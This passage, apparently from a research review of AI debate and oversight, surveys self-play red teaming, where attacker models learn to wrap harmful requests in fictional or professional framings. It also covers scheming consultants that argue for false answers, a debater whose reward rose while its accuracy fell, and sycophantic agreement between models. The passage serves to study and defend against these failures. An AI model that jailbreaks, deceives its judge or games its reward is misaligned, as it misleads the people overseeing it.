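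Keeping the old versions as opponents breaks the cycle. If the pool starts with one sweeping debater, a targeted attack wins 70 percent of the time against it, so a targeted debater joins. Targeted attacks still do best against this pair, but they win only 60 percent of the time, and another targeted debater joins. The best possible win rate is now 57 percent, and adding two cautious debaters lowers it to 55 and then 54. Over time, the pool approaches equal shares of the three styles, against which every style wins half the time. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play. It makes the pool varied, but not each debater in it, so a developer who deployed only the newest member could still get a debater with one style.

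DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained against a league of its past versions and opponents trained to find its weaknesses. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, credit this kind of training with reducing cycling and collapse into narrow strategies. They also cite OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 system whose designers randomised properties of the game to force it to vary its strategy.

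A pool of opponents can still lack variety. *PopGen* (2026), which studies cooperative games, describes five self-play experiments that each trained four policies from different random starts. In one game, the players had to settle on one of four landmarks. The policies covered all four landmarks in only one experiment, and in another they all chose the same one. Chance would do no better, since four random choices cover all four landmarks only about 9 percent of the time. Adding past versions to the pool didn't help, because they behaved like the finished policies and differed only in skill. Cooperating players gain by sharing a habit, so the problem may be milder between opponents.

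Randomness can also help against cycling. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats debate as a game that the same players repeat many times, with a very large number *N* of possible speeches. A player's regret is how much more it would have won by using the best single speech throughout. An efficient player that always picks the exact best response to its opponent's history can't, in general, keep its regret below roughly √*N*. If the player adds suitable random noise before choosing, its regret over *T* debates grows only with √(*T* ln *N*). With 2¹⁰⁰ possible speeches and 10,000 debates, √(*T* ln *N*) is about 830, or 0.08 per debate, ignoring constant factors, while √*N* is about a million billion, which is too large to guarantee anything over 10,000 debates.

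Chen and colleagues also ran debates with assigned answers on 100 reading questions, using GPT-3.5 in every role. The judge was right more often when they added noise to the scores the debaters saw and sampled the debaters' wording at random (*p* = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence because they tried three versions of the noise and trained none of the models. It doesn't show that noise would prevent cycling in training.

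### Measuring variety

Researchers can measure how much a set of texts varies in wording, meaning or strategy. Self-BLEU measures variety in wording by counting the short runs of words each text shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety.

To compare meanings, researchers convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They usually measure the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The average distance over all pairs gives a score for how varied the set is.

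To measure how varied the strategies are, researchers can label each text with its tactic and calculate an effective number of tactics, usually as exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of texts that use each tactic. Four tactics in equal use give an effective number of 4. If one tactic accounts for 85 percent of the texts and three others for 5 percent each, the number drops to 1.8.

### Attackers that train alongside their defenders

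The closest measurements to those needed for debate come from automated red teaming, in which an attacker model writes prompts intended to make a defender model break its safety rules. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to play both roles, using a system they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrote a given request, the defender responded, and another model scored the result.

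For comparison, they also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Joint training produced attacks that were 17.8 percent more varied, as measured by embeddings. Sorting the attacks into 35 tactics showed a larger difference. The attacker trained against the fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3 percent of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30 percent under joint training. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 with joint training. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also kept returning to a few themes, even when the requests it had to rewrite were about quite different things.

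But joint training didn't guarantee variety. In Self-RedTeam, each role reasons privately before it writes. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, joint training produced less varied attacks than training the attacker alone. Reasoning had the opposite effect in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), where models learned board games from example moves. Their choice of moves narrowed most when they reasoned first, and they often lost more variety than their gains in accuracy required. These models learned by imitation rather than self-play, so narrowing isn't unique to self-play.

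In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that attacks became less varied in AdvGRPO, their system for training a separate attacker and defender in alternation. They tried to prevent this by maintaining the attacker's token entropy, which measures its uncertainty about each next token. One method added a bonus for uncertainty at the start of each attack, and the other adjusted the training updates to keep entropy roughly level. They compared three attackers after 200 training steps.

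| | No safeguard | Entropy bonus | Adjusted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Shared wording (self-BLEU) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Successful attacks | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but less successful, and a slightly larger bonus made the attacker incoherent. The researchers read the attacks and found that the attacker still placed nearly every request inside a fictional or professional scenario, and that the bonus mainly changed which scenario it chose. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward varied strategies rather than varied wording, because the existing reward gives the attacker no reason to look for another framing once it finds one that works.

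All three attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. The results in the table are therefore consistent with Self-RedTeam's result for an attacker trained alone, but they don't show whether the two methods would work better if the defender were learning too.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs and had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 test requests. Tava compared only attacks on the same request, so that differences between requests would not inflate the measured variety. The average distance between attacks fell from about 0.23 to 0.14 in all three runs, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate rose from almost zero to between 58 and 81 percent.

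The decline was uneven. In two runs, variety rose at first, and in one it was 66 percent above its starting level after two updates. Anyone who measured variety only at that point would have concluded that joint training makes attacks more varied.

Some of the later decline in variety may come from attacks getting longer. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, and in two runs the average attack roughly doubled in length. In the final checks, variety was 37 to 39 percent below its starting level overall, but 28 to 32 percent below among attacks of similar length.

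The three runs lost about the same amount of distance but ended with different mixes of tactics. In one run, a single family of tactics accounted for 79 percent of successful attacks, while in another the largest family accounted for only 32 percent. Runs with similar scores for meaning can therefore differ greatly in strategy, although the tactic labels are rough because a program assigned them by comparing embeddings. Tava decided to end training after seeing low variety scores in all three runs, so the reported uncertainty is too small.

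### Why the results seem to conflict

These results may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training the attacker alone, while Tava compared a trained attacker with the same attacker before training. An attacker whose average distance fell from 0.23 to 0.14 alongside a learning defender might have fallen to 0.10 against a fixed one. In that case, joint training would reduce variety but preserve more of it than training the attacker alone. Tava didn't train an attacker against a fixed defender, so the experiment can't show whether joint training caused the narrowing.

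That can't be the whole explanation, because variety stayed high throughout joint training in Self-RedTeam. The systems differed in other ways that could matter. Self-RedTeam drew on 26,000 requests, half of them harmless, and used the same weights for attacker and defender. Each of Tava's runs used separate models for the two roles and trained the attacker on the same 96 requests throughout. A small, fixed set of requests may make it easier for the attacker to settle on one approach, but neither experiment tested this.

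A narrow attacker doesn't always produce a weak defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared defenders trained from the same starting model. Theirs gave harmful answers less often than Self-RedTeam's on all four safety benchmarks, including one where the rates were 8.1 and 16.8 percent. They still suspect that a narrow range of attacks left their defender less prepared for unfamiliar ones. Variety matters mostly for errors that training would otherwise miss, and a benchmark may reveal few of them.

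### Training against several defenders

OpenAI's red-teaming system offers some evidence that a mixed set of opponents helps keep an attacker's strategies varied. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Including many defenders, especially ones that resisted different types of attack, encouraged it to look for the weaknesses of each. If nine defenders were each vulnerable to a different tactic, an attacker with only one tactic would beat only one of them.

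To test whether an attacker had learned to tailor its attacks, the researchers trained it against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight, and the attacks didn't always work. This test measures variety by what the attacks do, so rewording alone doesn't count. However, some attacks may have failed only because they were unreliable, so the result is convincing only if they kept working on their original targets. An attacker could also pass by using one fixed attack for each defender. Wallace and colleagues found that the finished system also varied its attempts within a single setting, but they judged this by reading the attacks.

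They also tested for cycling by playing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost all the defenders, including the early ones, whereas in the three-style game the third version would have lost to the first. This test was wider than Kenton and colleagues' comparison in debate, which covered only nearby stages of training.

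### Questions that look different but need the same skill

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can satisfy a measure of variety without becoming more varied. It studied R-Zero, a self-play method in which a challenger writes questions and a solver answers them. If *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that give its most common answer, the challenger's reward is the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree, which suggests that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. The challenger also loses reward for questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch.

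The questions became more repetitive during training, even though the falling penalty suggested they were becoming more varied. GPT-4o compared each new question with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it labeled as repeats rose from 71 percent to 84 percent. The challenger could reuse old questions because the penalty applied only to repetition within the current batch. It could also reword a question that required the same reasoning.

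Two questions can share few words but pose the same math problem. One might be how many rabbits there are in a group of chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs, and the other how many cars there are among 20 cars and motorcycles with 56 wheels. Both reduce to *x* + *y* = 20 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 56, with the answer *y* = 8. Li and colleagues detect this kind of repetition in three steps.

1. A code-writing model turns each question into a short program that solves it, with neutral variable names instead of rabbits or cars.
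2. Another model converts the program into an embedding.
3. The researchers compare the embeddings of the programs rather than those of the questions.

R-Diverse uses this comparison to penalise repetition and keeps a memory of questions from earlier rounds. Repeats fell only from 59 percent to 53 percent. On a set of mathematics tests, a solver with four billion weights averaged 52.6 after five rounds, while the same model trained with R-Zero peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. Removing the memory lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing the wording of questions lowered it by 2.1.

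Dineen and colleagues found that almost all the narrowing in R-Zero's questions happened between the first and second rounds, and that standard measures of wording did not detect it. They blocked a random 15 or 25 percent of the challenger's vocabulary in each batch, which kept the questions varied in wording, meaning and how much a model could learn from them. With 25 percent blocked, an eight-billion-parameter solver's average score was 4.4 points higher, but a smaller solver's was 1.8 points lower.

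This complicates the conclusion that word-level interventions can't restore strategic variety. If a familiar strategy wins often enough, the reward for winning can outweigh an entropy bonus, but no reward lets a model use a blocked word. Blocking words might work less well in debate, where a critic may need a particular term to name an error.

### How far this carries over to debate

An attacker in red teaming can approach a request in many ways. A debater has to discuss the question it gets, and if it also has an assigned answer, it can't argue for the same one as its opponent. These restrictions make speeches differ in content, but they do much less to vary the method of argument. Self-RedTeam's attacker returned to the same themes when it trained alone, even though it received varied requests. The critic in the Qwen experiment likewise read a new solution each time but repeatedly objected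 that the proof was incomplete.

The judge in debate training is also usually frozen. In joint red teaming, an attack that works too often stops working because the defender learns to resist it. A critic's trick can work on a frozen judge indefinitely unless the proposer learns to avoid or answer it. Debate therefore resembles training an attacker against a fixed defender when the tricks depend on the judge's weaknesses. Among models that reasoned privately, Self-RedTeam lost the most variety in that setup. Debate is closer to joint training when the critic finds real errors, because the proposer can learn to stop making them. The experience with GPT-Red suggests using several judges with different weaknesses, though this wouldn't help against errors that all of them share.

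Researchers running debate experiments have published little about how varied the debaters' arguments are. The performance measures Kenton and colleagues list are accuracy, reward and how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. If one kind of objection kept winning votes, a critic could settle on it without changing any of these measures much. Kenton and colleagues' account of Bob's habits comes from reading transcripts. Arnesen and colleagues counted how often trained consultants reused their own quotations, but that count can't show whether a debater argues the same way from one question to the next.

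Averaging the distance between speeches on different questions would be misleading, because a critique of a geometry proof and a critique of a probability calculation use different words even if both only complain about missing steps. Comparing several attempts at the same task, as Tava does, avoids this problem. The training method used by Kenton and colleagues already produces suitable data. At each step, it picks a turn in a debate and samples several responses to the same preceding text. When that turn is Bob's, the responses are all critiques of a single solution, and researchers could compare them at the start and end of training without generating anything new.

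A version of the GPT-Red transfer test could show whether a critique is specific to its target. Researchers could take a critique that raises the judge's rejection rate by, say, 30 percentage points and attach it to a different wrong solution to the same problem. If it still raised the rate by 28 points, it would be a generic attack, whereas an increase of only 3 points would mean that its effect depended on something in the original solution.

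Researchers could find out which errors a narrowed critic misses by planting known ones, such as wrong sums, overlooked cases and unjustified assumptions, in otherwise correct solutions. Suppose a critic found 60 percent of each kind before training, and afterwards found 95 percent of the wrong sums but only 20 percent of each of the other two. If two-thirds of the planted errors were wrong sums, its overall detection rate would rise from 60 to 70 percent, even though it had become worse at finding the other two kinds.

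## Whether assigned sides help a judge more than chosen ones

A critic told to object must do so even when a solution has no errors. The fourth view is that nobody should assign sides. Debaters would argue only for answers they would give anyway, so the judge would see a dispute only where the models disagree. An objection would then again be evidence that something is wrong. The worry is that models left to choose will agree too easily and share their mistakes.

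### Letting the consultant choose

The case for letting models choose their side began with consultancy, where researchers usually gave a single model a random answer to defend. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed training the consultant to pick an answer and argue for it as convincingly as possible. After training, developers would use the answer it picked.

Training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, a consultant that chooses its own side has to argue for the truth to get the most reward. This holds even if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against its developers, as long as it seeks reward.

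Letting a consultant choose its side could even work better than debate when the judge is erratic. In one of Roger's simplified models, the true case is a little more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions vary a lot. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the true case wins about 56 percent of direct comparisons, so a developer who follows the judge's verdicts is right that often. A consultant that can't predict the judge's errors does best by choosing the true side on every question, so a developer who follows the consultant's choices is always right. The gain comes from using the trained model's choice instead of the judge's verdict, and the 2018 debate game also allows this.

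Choosing a side also gives the model a reason to work the problem out. A debater with an assigned answer gains little from a long calculation whose result it can't predict, because half the time the result will help its opponent. A consultant that chooses its own answer can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

Commenters on the proposal doubted that truth has this advantage when a model argues alone. One pointed out that a model could argue plausibly that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either argument. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and has to choose between them. When the false answer is more convincing, a scheming consultant that chooses its own side will always argue for it, while one assigned a side at random will do so only half the time. Roger accepts that random assignment has an advantage when the judge can't tell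 good arguments from bad, but notes that a developer who knew this could toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

Another commenter, who had used random assignment in experiments, thought open consultancy was a good baseline but said a fair comparison would use debaters who also choose their sides.

### Open debate in 2024

Kenton and colleagues made roughly that comparison in 2024, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. On every task, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy with randomly assigned answers. But they did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could quote from an article the judge couldn't see.

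When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge found the consultant equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge followed the first debater's choice less often than it had followed the consultant's. It did slightly worse when the debater's choice was right and much better when that choice was wrong.

Whether an opponent helps overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model has chosen correctly and raises it by 30 points when the model has chosen wrongly. Overall accuracy rises by 5.5 points if the model is right 70 percent of the time, but falls by 1.5 points if it is right 90 percent of the time. In training, the wrong answers may matter more, because each one the judge approves teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

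Despite its name, open debate let only the first debater defend the model's own answer. On a question with two answers, this produces the same kind of transcript as an assigned debate, with a label showing which side the model prefers. The experiment therefore shows that an opponent can limit the damage from a model's mistaken choice, but it can't show that choosing a side improves anyone's arguments.

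After Roger questioned the results for open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues looked for bugs and corrected them. Roger most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be convincing would eventually argue for answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to defend. The Google DeepMind runs without Bob came close to testing this in 2026. In those runs, Alice chose its own answers, and its accuracy eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Alice may have stopped checking its work rather than picked answers it thought were wrong, but in either case, letting it choose its answers did not protect the judge from being misled.

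### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues let the opponent choose its side as well, so the critic could agree with the proposer's solution. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution, so it had to check an answer rather than rely on the debaters for hidden facts.

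The judge's score was its macro-F1, which penalises judges that approve nearly everything. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions, rejects *b* wrong ones and makes *e* errors, its macro-F1 is the average of 2*a*/(2*a* + *e*) and 2*b*/(2*b* + *e*). When 61 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves them all is 61 percent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change with a critic |
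|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |

The two small differences could easily be due to chance, but the three large ones could not. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, mainly because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic. Adding a second consultant didn't close the gap on the programming problems, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit there.

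In the three successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower, and its rejection rate for correct ones hardly changed. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

Speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference to the verdict. In those three pairings, a judge that read only the solution and the critic's opening agreed with a judge that read the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. This applies to verdicts on finished solutions, and replies might still be useful in training, where a debater can learn from them.

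### When a critic is worth listening to

Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Models that solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems by themselves correctly judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was also better at classifying solutions than a judge who read only the solution, so the gap between checking and writing didn't predict where a critic would help. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better.

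The judge also had to check what the critic claimed. A review of transcripts with correct verdicts found that judges in the successful pairings did their own checking 78 to 100 percent of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one, because it began summarising the two sides instead.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so either one might explain the results. The transcript review also can't show how carefully judges checked when they were wrong, because its rates cover only correct verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako later reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which accounts for part of the drop, but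 they still concluded that judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic much of the time.

If judges follow the critic this closely, its mistakes matter a great deal. The critic mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles. A critic free to agree therefore tends to fail the test of persistence, whereas the reflex critics that emerged in training failed by attacking correct solutions.

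None of these experiments included a critic told to disagree. The gains show that having a critic can help, but not whether letting it choose its side helps. Researchers could test this by having one model critique the same solutions twice, once choosing its side and once told to object, and showing both critiques to the same judge.

### Assisted grading or debate?

One researcher who read the results objected that the setup was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than adversarial debate. The critic works out its verdict in a chain of reasoning that both debaters can read, and it isn't rewarded for defeating the proposer. According to this objection, supervision methods need to be tested against models that are trying to win.

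Elasky and Nakasako agreed that their format was collaborative. They planned to train models on it with a reward that is only partly competitive. When the two sides disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, both earn nothing if they are right and are penalised if they are wrong.

Such a reward could discourage critics from attacking by reflex. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the judge upholds 20 percent of objections to right solutions. Attacking a right solution then earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a critic that is sure the solution is right does better by agreeing. Under a constant-sum reward, it does better by attacking. But the penalty for shared mistakes works only if the judge or an answer key can reveal them, and without that penalty two models could agree on everything and lose nothing.

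The same reader pointed out that macro-F1 can favour debate unfairly, because a judge that guesses at random scores higher if it approves half the solutions than if it approves nearly all of them. Elasky and Nakasako therefore recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Random guessing averages 50 percent on this measure, whatever the approval rate. They found that the three gains were still between 13 and 14.3 points. They also added competition mathematics, where a critic helped two of three pairings. One was the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on programming, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the models.

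### When cooperation beats opposition in theory

Some theorists have asked whether debaters should be opponents during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study how quickly two debaters learn the right answers when they don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and gives an argument, a Responder replies, and the judge rules. The debaters see the ruling but never the true answer. Under the judge's rule, a perfect Proposer can always defend the truth against any reply.

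One of their examples shows how an opponent can fail by not trying. The same question comes up in every round, and only one of the two available arguments is sound. If the Proposer uses the sound argument, the judge gives the true answer. If it uses the other, the judge rules whichever way the Responder suggests. A Responder that wants only to minimise its losses in the worst case has no reason to make an effort, because it would lose every round to a perfect Proposer anyway. It might endorse whatever the Proposer says. The Proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, and if the Responder endorses that answer, the error is never corrected.

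Lechner and colleagues solve this by counting only the losses the Responder could have avoided, which they call its regret. The Responder then exposes every unsound argument, and the Proposer loses 1.5 times on average before finding the right combination.

In another example, opponents that minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. The winning argument changes unpredictably from question to question, so even a Proposer that knows the answer can't be sure of winning more than half its debates. But the debaters know from the start that every question except one has the same answer, so a Proposer could always give that answer and make at most one mistake, without doing any worse in the worst case. Minimising worst-case regret therefore doesn't guarantee right answers, but the example doesn't show that opponents have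 to fail.

In this theory, both cooperators want to avoid mistakes. Developers can't reward that goal directly when they don't know the true answers, which is why Irving and colleagues rejected a shared reward for honesty. The proof therefore assumes that the participants act in good faith, though debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

Cooperation doesn't protect the debaters from a bad judge either. Let *d* be the largest number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperators can make with a perfect judge. For any *d*, Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which *k* wrong rulings cause mistakes in proportion to *k* × *d*. With *d* = 10 and *k* = 20, that is 200 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. A learner that sees labels directly can keep its number of mistakes much closer to the number of wrong labels.

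### Resolving a disagreement instead of arguing it out

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested cooperation with real models. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step that divided them. After each exchange, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's.

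| Models | Debate | Two separate cases | Collaboration | Always trusting the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

The first three columns show how often two weak judges were right. They were right least often after a debate, even though each model had chosen its own answer at the start. Forcing models to defend answers they reject can't explain that, unless they changed their minds during the debate and had to keep defending their original answers. The judges did better when they read two separate cases, so the exchange probably confused them.

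Collaboration beat debate by 13 points on average, but a judge could have done slightly better by always siding with the more accurate model. Only the second pair of models improved on that rule. A judge wouldn't know at first which model was more accurate, though developers could find out by testing both on questions with known answers.

In the collaborative condition, the judge rarely had a disagreement to settle, because the models agreed by the end at least 96 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the errors must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the model with the right answer adopts its partner's wrong one. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 or 4 points better than collaboration. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason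 honestly, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a model deceives its partner.

### How free debaters drift into agreement

Models often fall into agreement traps even when nobody tells them to cooperate. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, which here means agreeing to keep the peace rather than because the reasons are convincing. They had two or three models discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, and each model could change its answer.

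- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the models start out disagreeing and at least one is right. It is the share that don't end with everyone agreeing on the right answer.
- The negative agreement rate is how often a model gives up a right answer during a disagreement.
- The sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100 and records how far another model, GPT-5-mini, thinks an agent is echoing the others instead of reasoning for itself.

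On common-sense questions, the collapse rate was 86 percent for two copies of Llama 3.3 and 82 percent for two copies of Qwen3. Adding a judge reduced Qwen3's rate to 41 percent. This comparison overstates how much the judge helped, because two models that never agree count as a collapse, while a judge has to pick one of them. If one of the two models is right, choosing at random would give a collapse rate of 50 percent, so the judge did only a little better than guessing.

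Models that scored as more sycophantic also gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the two measures overlap, because a model that abandons a right answer usually adopts another participant's answer, and GPT-5-mini would tend to rate that as echoing.

Yao and colleagues then wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker", told to reason independently and be willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", told to seek harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Pairs of peacemakers were usually among the worst combinations. The best combinations often included a troublemaker and a peacemaker, but Qwen and Llama did best on common-sense questions when both were troublemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 percentage points. The troublemaker prompt leaves it up to the model when to object, so this kind of role might encourage persistence without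 forcing a model to attack right answers.

Longer discussions make the problem worse, because the models keep reading one another's answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, show how this weakens a majority vote. If the answers of *N* models have a correlation of *ρ*, their votes count as about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent votes. The researchers trained a model to weigh two of its own, often conflicting, attempts at a problem and reach a final answer, and it then did better in group discussions. The training rewarded correct final answers, so it works only where developers can check them.

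Models that are free to choose a side may also choose the one they expect the judge to prefer. When Carro and colleagues described the judge to debaters, the debaters often switched to the side that judge seemed likely to favour. Two models may therefore agree only because both have adopted what they take to be the judge's opinion.

### The same debates before people and AI judges

Assigning sides guarantees that the true answer has an advocate even when both models would have chosen the false one, but it also gives the false answer an equally able advocate. Experiments with human and AI judges suggest that assigning sides helps some judges and hurts others.

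*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates about scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic, so their initial accuracy was low.

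| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two changes could be. People who questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. This makes debate look better than consultancy, but the people who read debates had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance in an experiment with 507 people divided among five conditions.

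The experimenters suggest that debate helps most when judges learn something new from it. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had less to learn. The clearest case of harm was Gemma, which began with the right answer nearly three-quarters of the time but fell close to chance after reading two skilful cases. It might have kept more of its right answers if the critic had been free to agree, though nobody tested that. For people who began with a false belief, a critic that shared it would not have helped.

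Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, when it questioned a single consultant, so an assigned opponent wasn't the only thing that could mislead it. The experimenters suspect that it was too close in ability to the debaters to gain much from them, while small models like Gemma were too weak to evaluate the arguments. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge benefits only if the critic knows better than the judge and the judge can check the critic's claims.

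Judges who confer can drift into agreement just as debaters do. In some runs, the experimenters put three copies of one AI model on a judging panel and gave them true or false beliefs about the topic. Requiring a consensus lowered the panel's accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Without that requirement, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right belief (26 percent) than a wrong one (18 percent). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. For human judges, combining their separate verdicts after the debate and giving more weight to confident judges worked best, raising accuracy from 46 to 65 percent.
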